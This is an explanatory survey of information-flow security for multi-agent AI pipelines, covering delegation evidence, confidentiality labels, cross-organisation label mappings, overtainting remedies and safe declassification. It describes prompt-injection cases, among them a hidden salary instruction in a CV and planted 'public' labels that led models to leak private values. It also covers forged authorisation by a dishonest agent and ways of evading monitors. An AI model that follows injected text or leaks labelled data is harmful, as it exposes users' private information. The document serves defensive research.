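Agents from different suppliers can exchange tasks through Agent2Agent, a shared communication protocol. Donno and colleagues used it to build a fictional medical reimbursement workflow involving a client, a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. When a claim arrives, the insurer can authenticate the hospital as the current caller, but this does not prove that the patient's agent authorised the amount. The insurer also needs evidence about the whole chain, which can record that authorisation but does not prove who sent the current request.

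The researchers added protection in layers. All four configurations could process an ordinary claim.

| Configuration | What it adds | Attacks this layer rejected | Median security processing | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic workflow | no extra security | none tested | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Caller context | signed information about the current caller | none tested separately | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
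| Chain evidence | a protected record of the authorised claim, the path and the expiry time | 9 of 10 | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Signed requests | a signature on each request | 5 of 5 | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

Donno and colleagues ran each attack only against the layer meant to detect it, so the table does not compare all four configurations on the same 15 attacks. The chain evidence was used to detect changes to the amount, beneficiary or treatment, as well as unexpected participants and expired or reused authorisations. Signed requests were used to detect impersonation and altered or repeated messages.

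The only attack that passed expanded the authority the hospital had received by adding permission to approve reimbursements. The path check missed it because it verifies that the expected parties appear in the expected order, but not that each party's authority is narrower than the previous one's. The test covered the path check alone. In the full system, an outsider without the key to the evidence could not have made this change unnoticed.

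A dishonest participant is a bigger problem, because every party that creates or verifies the evidence shares one secret key. In a separate test, the hospital's agent raised the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000, produced new evidence with the shared key and passed every check. A signature that only the patient's agent could make would have exposed the change.

Even perfect evidence of this kind proves only the authority to make a claim. It would not stop the insurer from forwarding the patient's diagnosis to someone else.

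### Labels that the model reads

A restriction can also travel as text in the data, but it then depends on the next agent respecting it. In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) tested whether a label on a local tool's result affects what an agent sends to a remote agent. The sending agent read an invented customer record and then chose whether to message the remote agent. The sending agent's instructions prohibited sending confidential or sensitive content without authorisation.

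Each of ten records came in three versions with identical customer details. One began "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", one began "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" and one had no label. Each of four models received every version four times, for 480 trials in all. The table gives the number of trials out of 40 in which the outgoing message contained an exact copy of at least one of six private values.

| Model | Confidential label | No label | Public label |
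|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

Three of the four models disclosed more when the record carried a public label. With Claude Sonnet 5, the label was mainly associated with whether the model sent a message at all, because every message it sent contained at least one private value. Mahapatra calls the result an association in one configuration. Because the design was matched, the label probably caused the difference within that configuration, but ten invented records provide little evidence about other tasks.

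The experiment cannot show whether a confidential label protects data. Three models disclosed nothing from unlabelled records, so a label could not have reduced their disclosures. The exact-match test would also miss paraphrased disclosures.

A mistaken or planted "public" label could have the same effect as a genuine one, so protection still depends on a monitor with trusted labels. When data crosses into another organisation, the monitor also has to be able to interpret the other organisation's labels.

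### Translating labels between organisations

Suppose a company has three levels, Public < Team < Board, and its supplier has two, Staff < Managers. One function, f, translates the company's labels into the supplier's, and another, g, translates the supplier's labels into the company's. Both must preserve order, so if information may flow from Team to Board at the company, the supplier must allow it to flow from f(Team) to f(Board).

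Preserving order is enough when data travels only one way, but Bhardwaj and Prasad (2019) show in *Only Connect, Securely* that it can fail when data comes back. The table compares two order-preserving ways of translating the supplier's labels.

| Company label | Supplier label | Back at the company, safe mapping | Back at the company, unsafe mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Staff | Team | Public |
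| Team | Staff | Team | **Public** |
| Board | Managers | Board | Board |

The supplier gives the company's Public and Team information the same label. The unsafe mapping returns Public information as Public, but it can also return Team information as Public. The safe mapping returns both as Team.

The safe mapping is a Lagois connection, a pair of order-preserving functions that meet four conditions for every company label p and supplier label q:

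```
p ≤ g(f(p))          f(g(f(p))) = f(p)
q ≤ f(g(q))          g(f(g(q))) = g(q)
```

The two conditions on the left require that a round trip never lower a label. The unsafe mapping breaks the first, since Team comes back as Public. The two conditions on the right stop labels from rising further with each additional trip. In the safe mapping, Public rises to Team on the first trip and stays there.

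Agreements between organisations that look harmless can also lead to forbidden flows when combined with the flows inside each organisation. In an example from Bhardwaj and Prasad, a college and a university agree that their faculties may share information, and that the university's Dean of Colleges may exchange information with the college's Dean of Students. Inside the university, information can flow from the faculty to the Dean of Colleges. Information can therefore pass from the college's faculty through the university to the college's Dean of Students, which the college's policy forbids.

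*Secure Information Flow Connections* (Bhardwaj and Prasad, 2020) shows that a program can check a proposed mapping between two organisations' labels in time proportional to the number of labels. The organisations can limit the check to the labels they use for transfers and keep the rest of their policies private. If one of them changes its labels, they can rebuild the mapping without reanalysing all their software. The security guarantee assumes that both organisations enforce their own policies and that a transfer mechanism they both trust applies the agreed labels.

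With three organisations, safe pairs may not be enough. Suppose an auditor with the levels Open < Closed joins the company and the supplier. The company and the auditor translate Public to Open and back, send Team and Board to Closed, and return Closed as Board. The supplier and the auditor match Staff with Open and Managers with Closed. Each pair forms a Lagois connection, but data can take this route:

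```
company Team → supplier Staff → auditor Open → company Public
```

In *Formalisation and Extension of Lagois Connections for Secure Information Flow*, Ståhl, Gondelman and colleagues give a three-organisation example with the same structure. They prove that a network is secure exactly when any information that returns to an organisation through a loop has a label that the organisation's own policy would allow for it. If the links contain no loops, data can return only along the links it left by, so it is enough for each linked pair of organisations to be safe. They checked these results in Rocq, a system for computer-verified proofs.

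### Losing a restriction between sound controls

In the cascade problem, individually approved systems can form an unsafe network. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies a similar failure between the security controls in one agent pipeline. In its example, a policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter must replace this alias with a bank account number. A faulty adapter inserts an attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is valid, and the action is still an allowed payment. A permit issued after the substitution matches the attacker's payment exactly.

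A signature on the final action is therefore not enough. CONTINUITY requires a trusted directory to sign a statement linking the alias to the account, which a compromised adapter cannot forge. The verifier checks the adapter's output against this statement. The same method lets other fields change legitimately along the way if someone has defined the allowed change and can verify it.

Zheng and Yang prove that every protected action has valid evidence leading back to its original authorisation if seven conditions hold:

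1. The chain starts with a grant from a trusted issuer.
2. Each component establishes the facts that the next one relies on.
3. Every security-relevant field stays the same or changes by a verified rule.
4. Authority does not grow, and data restrictions do not weaken, without separate authorisation.
5. The approval and the final action match exactly.
6. The last component checks for expiry, revocation and reuse immediately before it acts.
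7. Every route to a protected action passes through such a check.

The proof holds even if an attacker controls the language model. The third and fourth conditions keep restrictions in force along the chain. If a component drops a label that a later decision needs, the later component cannot distinguish restricted items from unrestricted ones, so it must either refuse both or risk releasing a restricted one.

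The researchers tested 32 kinds of fault in four settings, with 20 variations of each, for 2,560 attacks in total.

| Controls | Attacks that caused a harmful action |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 100% |
| Policy gateway | 96.9% |
| Gateway that also checks provenance | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Policy gateway and final permit | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The gateway and the final permit still failed when used together because neither verified what happened between them. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks, each including a legitimate change from an alias to an address.

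These are conformance tests, much like DelegateGuard's basic attacks. Zheng and Yang chose the faults and built the incomplete systems for comparison, and they ran no language model. The percentages depend on their mix of faults and do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. The zero also depends on trusted sources providing correct information. If the directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, CONTINUITY will approve the payment with valid evidence.

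## Why do restrictions pile up, and what can be done about it?

Merging data can make its label stricter but never looser, and an agent that does several jobs in one conversation collects labels from all of them. This leads to overtainting, where data carries labels from sources that had little or no influence on it, and the monitor blocks harmless actions.

Suppose six items enter a single conversation with a company assistant, one per hop, and each has a list of outside parties who may read it. The monitor intersects these lists.

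| Hop | Item entering the conversation | Labels so far | Who may still receive a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | product manual, open to everyone | 1 | public website, customer, supplier, auditor |
| 2 | price list, open to customer, supplier and auditor | 2 | customer, supplier, auditor |
| 3 | customer's order, open to customer and auditor | 3 | customer, auditor |
| 4 | delivery record, open to customer and auditor | 4 | customer, auditor |
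| 5 | supplier's quote, open to supplier and auditor | 5 | auditor |
| 6 | staff notes, open to staff only | 6 | nobody outside |

The customer now asks when the order will arrive. The answer, "Thursday", comes only from the delivery record, which the customer may read. The monitor blocks the reply anyway, because the supplier's quote and the staff notes are in the same conversation. If the customer had asked after the fourth hop, the monitor would have allowed the same reply.

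*APPA* includes a short proof that reading more can never lift such a block.

### Longer chains and shared storage

Each extra item can rule out a recipient. If each item independently has a 90% chance of being open to the customer, the customer can still receive a message 53% of the time after six items, but only 12% of the time after twenty.

Labels also become less accurate along a chain of calls. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs a program placed in a prompt never reached the output, for example because the model ignored them or refused the request. If the output of a single call receives every input's label, about seven in eight of those labels are therefore correct. But if each of six calls in a row independently used 87% of its inputs, only 43% of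 the labels from the first call would still mark data that influenced the last output. The true figure for agents could be quite different, because their conversations are longer and more varied than these prompts.

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind most of the completion figures for Fides, CaMeL and SPA, probably understates the problem. *APPA* excludes the benchmark partly because its tasks usually end once the agent has read something and acted on it, which leaves no later harmless action for the accumulated labels to block.

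Starting a new conversation clears the context, but not the files the agent has written. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, stores labels on files so they last between sessions. While a command runs, the whole shell has one label, which combines the labels of every file and network address the command has used as input. Suppose a command reads a staff file and a public template, then writes a report and an activity log. Both outputs become staff-only, even if the log contains only times. If another command reads the log the next day, everything that command writes becomes staff-only too.

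Overtainting is the strongest practical argument for hop-by-hop checks. These checks don't track history, so the sixtieth transfer is no harder to approve than the first. Tracking history can make an agent much less useful. With label checks on, the basic GPT-4o agent failed most of AgentDojo's Slack tasks. A company whose monitor blocks that much work may start approving exceptions without reading them, or switch the monitor off.

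However, a hop-by-hop check would let the assistant send the customer the staff notes as well as the delivery date. It is better to track data more precisely, if possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the propagation of labels through language models an open problem. Fides hides data in variables. Researchers have also tried estimating which inputs affected the output, tracking smaller units of data, and reading risky data outside the main conversation.

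### Keeping only the influential labels

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft's permissive analysis, which keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. Costa and colleagues say the method identifies the messages that influenced the model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. In the delivery example, the model would answer from the delivery record, and the reply could go to the customer.

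Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions of their method. One uses prompts to retrieve the relevant inputs, and the other uses a language model that bases its predictions on the most similar stored examples. They compared both with a baseline that prompts the model to predict the right label itself. They report that, in an agent setting, their method assigned a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases, though this figure does not measure how many tasks were completed.

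Regenerating the answer preserves an important part of the guarantee, because the model no longer sees the discarded messages and cannot use their text. But they may have affected which messages the method kept. If a confidential note determines whether the assistant answers from the delivery record or the price list, the answer can reveal something about the note without carrying its label. A full guarantee would also have to cover how the method chooses which messages to keep.

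### Geometric Information Flow

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence without generating a new answer. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The paper's method, Geometric Information Flow, measures how much the probabilities of the next token would shift if those numbers changed slightly at random for one passage of the prompt. If the probabilities barely shift, the output reveals little about the passage.

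The score is a number of bits:

flow = ½ [ log₂(1 + τλ₁) + log₂(1 + τλ₂) + … ]

Here τ is the size of the random changes, and each λ measures how strongly the output responds to a change in one direction. A direction with τλ = 3 adds one bit, and a direction with no effect adds nothing. In an example from Štorek and colleagues, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the model follows it. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the company's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

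The researchers proved, and checked in Lean, that the score is locally sound, meaning that as τ approaches zero, the true information flow exceeds the score by at most an error that shrinks faster than τ. The guarantee covers only small numerical changes around one particular prompt, so replacing one word with another is too large a change to be covered.

The difference matters most when the model is confident. The sensitivity of a token with probability p includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but less than 0.01 at p = 0.99. Suppose a staff note says that an account is suspended, and the model is almost certain to answer "refuse". The score is close to zero because small changes to the numbers that represent the note hardly affect that answer, even though changing "suspended" to "active" would reverse it.

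Štorek and colleagues treat a zero GIF score as proof that nothing flowed. In one case, an agent turned private notes into a public comment that named a neighbour but left out a home address. GIF scored the address zero, while an attention-based method attributed 9% of the influence to it. Xu and colleagues prove that such a faint signal cannot establish that an input did not flow. The two proofs are compatible because they define flow differently, one by small perturbations and the other by whether the output reflects the input's content. Security labels need the second definition, so a low GIF score alone is not enough to remove a label safely.

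GIF is better at ranking suspicious passages. Its developers tested how well its 50 highest-scoring tokens separated runs that broke a policy from runs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six models, GIF scored 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks, but only 0.75 on a privacy-leak benchmark. The test also used the benchmarks' labels for which tokens were injected or private.

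In a more realistic test, a language model judged each action after seeing only the one to three most influential passages. It performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well as the same model reading the whole record. With one passage, it used 63–73% fewer tokens on the prompt-injection benchmarks. This makes GIF useful to a reviewer, but the final decision then depends on a language model's judgement. The tests also did not measure how much blocked work GIF would restore.

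### Removing labels at a known error rate

Sightline, a system by Xu and colleagues, removes labels while limiting how often it removes one wrongly. It records the model's attention, which governs how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. A model may attend to an input without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use. It then sets its threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of real flows.

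With the same target miss rate of 1%, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of unnecessary labels, depending on the model, while the stronger of two versions of GIF removed 0.6–12.1%. GIF gives some real flows a score near zero, so keeping them requires an extremely low threshold, which also keeps almost every unnecessary label.

In a replay of 120 steps of an agent under attack on AgentDojo, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real flows. These rates are measured against three language models' judgements of which inputs really flowed. An integrity policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. In a separate test that did not depend on the models' judgements, Sightline detected all 476 flows in which a planted value reappeared word for word.

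The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write text that does not resemble them. Errors also accumulate along a pipeline, as labels do. If a label has an independent 1% chance of disappearing at each call, it has a 5.9% chance of disappearing somewhere in six calls. At 3.9% per call, the chance is 21%.

### Tracking individual rows

A label on a whole database is too broad when only a few records cause the problem. When SPA shows results to the user, it already checks each item separately and redacts only those that fail, according to Girrens and Wang. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) applies the same idea to database rows.

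For example, a company may let an agent publish average pay by team, but only for teams of at least five people. In the system's policy language, the rule could be:

```
SOURCE Salaries
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Salaries.employee) >= 5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

When the agent asks for average pay by team, the system adds the condition to the query before the database runs it:

```
SELECT team, AVG(pay) FROM Salaries
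GROUP BY team
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT employee) >= 5
```

If the teams have twelve, seven and three members, the database returns the first two averages and leaves out the third. A single label on the salary table would have restricted all three averages, while ordinary read permission would have released all three. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) adds that such a policy must depend only on which rows contributed to a result. Databases rearrange queries to run them faster, and this should not change what the policy allows.

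Enforcing these policies by recording every contributing row, the obvious method, slows queries by anywhere from 20% to a factor of 10,000. Data Flow Control avoids keeping this record by computing the policy's conditions as part of the query. Summers and Wu tested it on a standard set of analytical queries with one simple policy. On DuckDB, it added less than 10% to the running time of every query but one. That query only checks whether a matching row exists, and the system has to turn the check into a slower join. The average overhead across five database engines was also close to zero. DAPLab, the Columbia University group developing the system, gives the example of a query whose running time rose from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds.

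The check is deterministic, but it covers one query at a time. Suppose six people earn an average of $50,000, and after one leaves, the other five average $48,000. Both averages satisfy the rule, yet together they reveal that the person who left earned $60,000. DAPLab also lists flows between tool calls and across several turns as future work. If an agent copies salaries into an intermediate table and queries that table later, the original policy does not yet apply to the copy. Once a result enters a language model's context, the system can no longer trace which row influenced which word.

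### Reading in a disposable branch

*APPA* keeps the conservative rule for merging labels but lets an agent read risky material in a temporary copy of its conversation. Before each tool call, the monitor computes what the conversation's label would become. If the call would tighten the label, the monitor pauses the call and lists the ways to proceed.

One example begins with a customer-support ticket that only employees may read. The agent wants to use it to file a public report on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the agent simply fetched the ticket, the conversation would become internal and the monitor would block the report. Recovery through a branch works as follows:

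1. The agent asks to fetch the ticket. The monitor finds that this would narrow the conversation's readers from the public to employees, and pauses the call.
2. The agent opens a branch, which starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. The agent also fixes the form of the result, such as one of eight software components and one of four severity levels.
3. The branch fetches the ticket, and only the branch's label becomes internal.
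4. The branch returns a component and a severity. The monitor checks that both are on the permitted lists and discards the rest of the branch.
5. The monitor gives the result the label that the company's policy assigns to results of this form. If the policy lets the public read them, the main conversation stays public and the agent can file its report.

A trusted program could instead remove the private details before the ticket enters the main conversation. If the agent accepts the tighter label and reads the ticket directly, it can no longer file the public report. An authorised person or program may still approve one exact email to someone outside the permitted readers, but that approval does not loosen the label for later messages.

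The branch has to open before the agent reads the ticket. A branch opened afterwards would inherit the internal label, since otherwise the agent could use branches to get around restrictions. Discarding a branch does not undo actions taken inside it, such as sending an email.

As with Fides's true-or-false answers, the restricted form limits how much information can leak, but text hidden in the ticket could still make the result wrong. Eight components and four severity levels give 32 possible results, so one result can carry at most five bits. Many branches could together release several results, each carrying up to five bits. Passing the form check therefore never makes a result public or trusted without a separate policy decision.

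*APPA* reports tests on 20 multi-step office scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of 200 runs. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35% when it could not carry out the suggested repairs. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. A control version with open permissions completed 90.5%, but attacks succeeded in 33% of its runs. Recovery therefore restored nearly all the work that strict blocking would have lost.

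These scenarios suit the system because its developers designed them to exercise its features. On an existing benchmark of attacks on agents, it completed 14 to 23 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent under standard prompts, depending on the model. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because in three of the memory tasks the restricted form often produced a correct answer without the exact phrase the benchmark required.

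### What each remedy restores and risks

| Remedy | Harmless work restored | New errors | Can it help after the data has entered the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive analysis | a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases | discarded messages can affect which ones remain | yes |
| Geometric Information Flow | 0.6–12.1% of unnecessary labels removed at a 1% miss rate | misses inputs behind confident answers | yes |
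| Sightline | 43.9–65.6% of unnecessary labels removed at the same miss rate | misses a small share of real flows at each call | yes |
| Data Flow Control | permitted rows from a query that also produces forbidden ones | misses flows spread over several queries | no |
| APPA's branches | completion rises from 56.5% to 88% in its own scenarios | false answers in the permitted form, and small leaks through the choice of answer | no |

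Only the last row counts finished tasks, so the table does not show which remedy restores the most work. The remedies differ more clearly in when they can be used. In the delivery example, the assistant could have read the supplier's quote and the staff notes in branches, which would have kept the conversation open to the customer. After the sixth hop, only a method that estimates influence could release the word "Thursday" without someone approving the message. A company should therefore use branches and row-level policies where it can foresee the problem, and allow estimated labels only where it can tolerate an occasional leak.

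## Who may lift a restriction, and how is release kept safe?

Even accurate labels block some transfers that a company wants. A pay summary depends on the HR records, so its label keeps it off the web until someone with authority declassifies it. Integrity labels cause the same difficulty. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact, and the agent looks up the name in a trusted directory. The agent can use the directory's answer to decide where the report goes only if the company has given the directory that role. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, following it would widen the user's permission, and the document has no authority to widen it.

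Conventional software needs exceptions to its information-flow restrictions too. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) point out in *Declassification* that even a failed login releases a little information about the password, because the user learns that one guess was wrong.

Each exception ends an end-to-end restriction at the point of release. In the HR-to-newsletter pipeline, the monitor blocks posts whose label includes H. Once a release point removes H from a digest, every later check treats the digest as press material. Suppose one release point lets out only team averages, while another lets out any text that the summary agent marks as safe. The second can release individual salaries, so the first no longer limits what reaches the web. The pipeline is therefore no stricter than its most permissive release point, and it may be less strict, because two acceptable releases can together reveal something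 that neither reveals alone.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information leaves, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule for publishing pay figures could specify all four.

| Dimension | Rule for the newsletter | Possible failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| What | average pay, for teams of at least five | individual salaries leave along with the averages |
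| Who | the HR officer decides | an outsider chooses which figures leave |
| Where | only the HR release program may remove the label | the summary agent removes it from its own drafts |
| When | after the board has approved the accounts | the figures leave early |

The first dimension has an exact definition. Let r and s be two possible versions of the salary records. If they have the same averages, the public must see the same output:

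average(r) = average(s) implies output(r) = output(s).

An observer can then learn only the averages. If the policy releases nothing, the outputs must match for every pair r and s, which is ordinary noninterference.

A program can break this rule even if it publishes only the result of an averaging function. If an earlier step overwrites every salary with one person's, the "average" is that person's salary. The release program therefore has to check that it is working from the original records.

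A policy that limits how much information is released also needs to control who chooses which information that is. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that releases at most four digits of a card number at each purchase. Because the policy doesn't fix which four, someone who can choose them could collect all sixteen digits over four purchases.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with controlled permissions, ties each release to one actor, one destination, one payload, and specific versions of the source data and policy. Each permission can be used only once. Together, these conditions cover all four dimensions, but the system cannot control what the recipient does after delivery.

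A release should also leave the other checks in force. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a naive definition that accepts any difference between two runs if one of them has executed a release command. This definition would accept a program that publishes one cleared figure and then the whole salary file. A monitor that clears a conversation's label after a single approval has the same flaw. APPA avoids this by limiting the approval to one exact email.

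### Untrusted data must not choose what leaves

Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed in 2001, concerns who controls a release. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches it. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that fails:

```
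p := u * s
```

Here s is secret, and the attacker can read p and change u. If u starts at 0, an attacker who only watches sees 0 and learns nothing, but one who sets u to 1 sees the secret.

An agent fails in the same way if a stranger's email can influence which file it summarises for release. Even if the summarising step works as intended, the stranger has chosen what the agent releases. To prevent this, the system must release only trusted data and let only trusted data influence the decision to release it.

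Endorsement needs a matching rule, which Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, call transparent endorsement. A system may endorse data only if the people who supplied it could read it. Their example is a password checker. This version fails:

```
check(guess: untrusted, secret)
    g := endorse(guess)
    return declassify(g = password)
```

The program satisfies the rule for declassification because it endorses the guess before using it. But the labels let faulty or malicious code elsewhere copy the password into `guess`, since secret information may flow to another secret place. If that happens, the comparison returns true, and someone who doesn't know the password gets in.

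The version that passes differs by one word:

```
check(guess: untrusted, public)
    g := endorse(guess)
    return declassify(g = password)
```

The password can no longer flow into `guess`, because the password is secret and `guess` is now public. Whoever supplies the guess can now read it, so a correct guess means that this person knew the password. The first program was less secure because it gave `guess` a stricter confidentiality label.

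Cecchetti and colleagues find the same flaw in a sealed-bid auction. If the label hides both bids from both bidders, Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus one" without seeing her number. Labelling each bid as readable by its bidder prevents this. Nonmalleable information flow combines the rules for declassification and endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where a malleable cipher lets someone alter an encrypted message in a predictable way without reading it.

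Both rules rest on one condition, which Cecchetti (2025) states in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*: everyone who can influence the data must also be able to read it. If W is the set of people who may have influenced the data and R is the set of permitted readers, the system may lift a restriction only if

W ⊆ R.

The condition also applies to any information that led the program to the release.

This makes the order of an agent's steps important. A system may declassify data labelled (T, H), trusted and confidential, and endorse data labelled (U, L), untrusted and public. It may do neither with data labelled (U, H), because an outsider who cannot read the data may have influenced it. An agent's conversation is labelled (U, H) once the agent has read both a confidential record and a stranger's email. The company should therefore clear the summary and verify the email's reply address separately,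 before both enter the same conversation. If the agent reads the record and the email first, the rule permits no release. If the email instead comes from a customer who may already read the record, W ⊆ R can still hold.

### What the real-ideal account clarifies

The 2017 definition compares four runs of a program at a time and refers to the release commands in the program's code. Kanniwadi and Myers instead base their definition on what an attacker can do, using a method from cryptography. Under this definition, a program is secure if, for every real attacker, some more restricted attacker could produce the same trusted output and learn the same information. The properties differ only in how they restrict that second attacker.

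| Property | Can the restricted attacker read public data? | Can it change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | no | no |
| Robust declassification | yes | no |
| Transparent endorsement | no | only to values it supplies itself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | yes | only to values it supplies itself |

The restricted attacker cannot submit "Alice's bid plus one" because Bob does not supply that value himself, so the faulty auction fails the test. But if the auctioneer's program always announces 0, changing a bid has no effect. The 2017 definition still rejects this program because it contains an endorsement command, while the new definition accepts it.

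Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that if a program passes their type checker, every real attack is equivalent to one that only supplies values at endorsement commands and only reads results at declassification commands. Programmers had long assumed this, and it means reviewers can concentrate on those commands. The proof, which was checked in Rocq, assumes that an attacker can read whatever it can change, and it does not account for information that leaks when a program fails to finish. Like the proofs for intransitive and nontransitive policies, it could cover the code around a language model but not the model's judgement that a summary is safe.

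*The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) argues that release does not have to weaken noninterference, contrary to the usual view. It presents a type system that records both what a result depends on and what it must not depend on. The interaction of the two yields robust release while preserving full noninterference.

### Release points in an agent pipeline

A company could release its HR digest through an ordinary program, a language model, an answer chosen from a fixed list, or a person.

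| Release point | What can pass | What untrusted text can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed redaction program | everything its rules leave in | supply or select the input | the remaining details may reveal the secret |
| Summarising model | any text | steer the summary | nothing limits the content |
| Answer from a list of n | at most log₂ n bits per answer | cause a wrong answer | the answer may trigger a larger release |
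| Human approval | whatever the person approves | mislead the person | missing information and inattention |

A redaction program is the easiest of these to inspect, and a company can authorise it once, in advance. POLIS's provenance guard similarly accepts a file after authorised sanitisation. But deleting sensitive words may not be enough. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows why a user is unavailable and must help schedule a meeting. Even if a program deletes the word "medical", the pattern of unavailable hours may reveal the reason.

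The MNC system starts from what the recipient needs. The application's developer defines a set of possible disclosures, which might range from a full explanation to a single free time slot. MNC discards those that break the policy or give too little information for the task, then releases the remaining one with the lowest estimated risk. A contract attached to the disclosure specifies its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime, and whether anyone may forward, log or store it. The terms for anything derived from the disclosure can be stricter but not looser.

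In one test, MNC and a simpler system released identical text. The simpler system then allowed unauthorised forwarding, logging, long-term storage and retrieval after the disclosure expired, while MNC blocked all four. So lifting one restriction doesn't have to end all control over the data, as long as later transfers still pass through the monitor.

A second version of MNC limits what repeated disclosures reveal together. If r is the estimated risk from everything disclosed so far, each new disclosure costs

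max(0, r after the disclosure − r before it).

The system refuses a disclosure that would exceed the total budget. This check is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and the "minimum" disclosure is only the best of the options the developer listed.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) separates proposing a release from making it. A model may propose a value, such as a file path or a time interval, but its output stays untrusted until ordinary code checks it against the policy. The code then issues a value that is valid for one destination field. A correctly formatted value can still fail the check, and long explanations are always treated as data.

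Endorsements can also build on each other. In the LLMbda calculus, an endorsement has no effect inside code built from untrusted data, because the result keeps the label of the context in which the code runs. But if an earlier step endorsed that data, the code runs as trusted and can endorse more. Garby and colleagues propose marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again.

### How one bit can release a whole file

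A short answer, like Fides's true-or-false answers, is too short to contain an attacker's instruction. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an untrusted email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply.

Zhou and Zhang show a limit of this reasoning. Suppose a workflow sends a source the question "Is this draft approved for external release?" and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries at most one bit, but a "yes" can release the whole confidential draft outside the company. The harm depends on what the system does with the answer, so limiting the answer's size doesn't limit the harm. Robust declassification rules out the release if the source is untrusted, because untrusted data would then determine whether the draft leaves the company.

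A safer test is whether the company would accept the consequences of every possible answer. It probably would for the email categories, since the worst result is a wrong subject line. It would not for the draft, so someone with authority must approve the release.

Some tasks have no short list of acceptable answers. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number could be almost anything. Garby and colleagues argue that the endorsement is then legitimate only because the user chose to trust the file. The formal rules can ensure that the user makes this choice before the agent reads the file, but they cannot verify that the account number is correct.

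### What an approver needs to see

A person can judge a case that no rule anticipated, but only from the information on the screen. A useful request to publish a newsletter post might look like this:

```
Send to:      public website
Exact text:   "Average pay in the design team rose by 4%."
Draws on:     HR records (staff only), press folder (public)
Also read:    an email from outside the company
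Approval for: this post only, until 17:00 today
Alternative:  publish without the pay figure
```

The third and fourth lines matter most for an end-to-end check. Without them, the approver cannot tell that the sentence draws on restricted records or that a stranger may have influenced it. The monitor should fill in these lines from its own labels, because if the agent writes the request, injected text can shape the explanation as well as the post.

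Later steps must also preserve the limits of the approval. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but has no record of the permitted recipient or content. Summaries can also obscure these limits by mixing facts with someone's approval, so that a later agent cannot tell what that person approved. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement to its original evidence and recording which decisions that source may influence.

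Frequent requests create another problem, often called approval fatigue. If one request in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time and may see little sign of a mistake. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related operations and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, so that people see mainly unclear cases and requests for more access. However, a broader approval covers actions that the reviewer has not seen in detail. A company can avoid some of this trade-off by using fixed programs for routine releases and having people review the rest.

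### Should a model act as the release point?

The best argument for using a model is that the safety of many releases depends on what the text means. A fixed program can remove a name but may miss that "the only engineer in the Oslo office" identifies someone. A model is more likely to notice, and it can read far more drafts than a human reviewer. It can also rewrite a draft to remove the sensitive detail, while a simple filter could only block the draft.

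But a model that reads text to judge it can also be influenced by that text. If the draft or the conversation contains a stranger's words, those words may affect the decision to release, which robust declassification forbids. Testing does not remove this problem, because a model that decides correctly in 99% of ordinary cases may do much worse on text written to mislead it. Auditors also cannot read a model's release rule the way they can read a redaction program.

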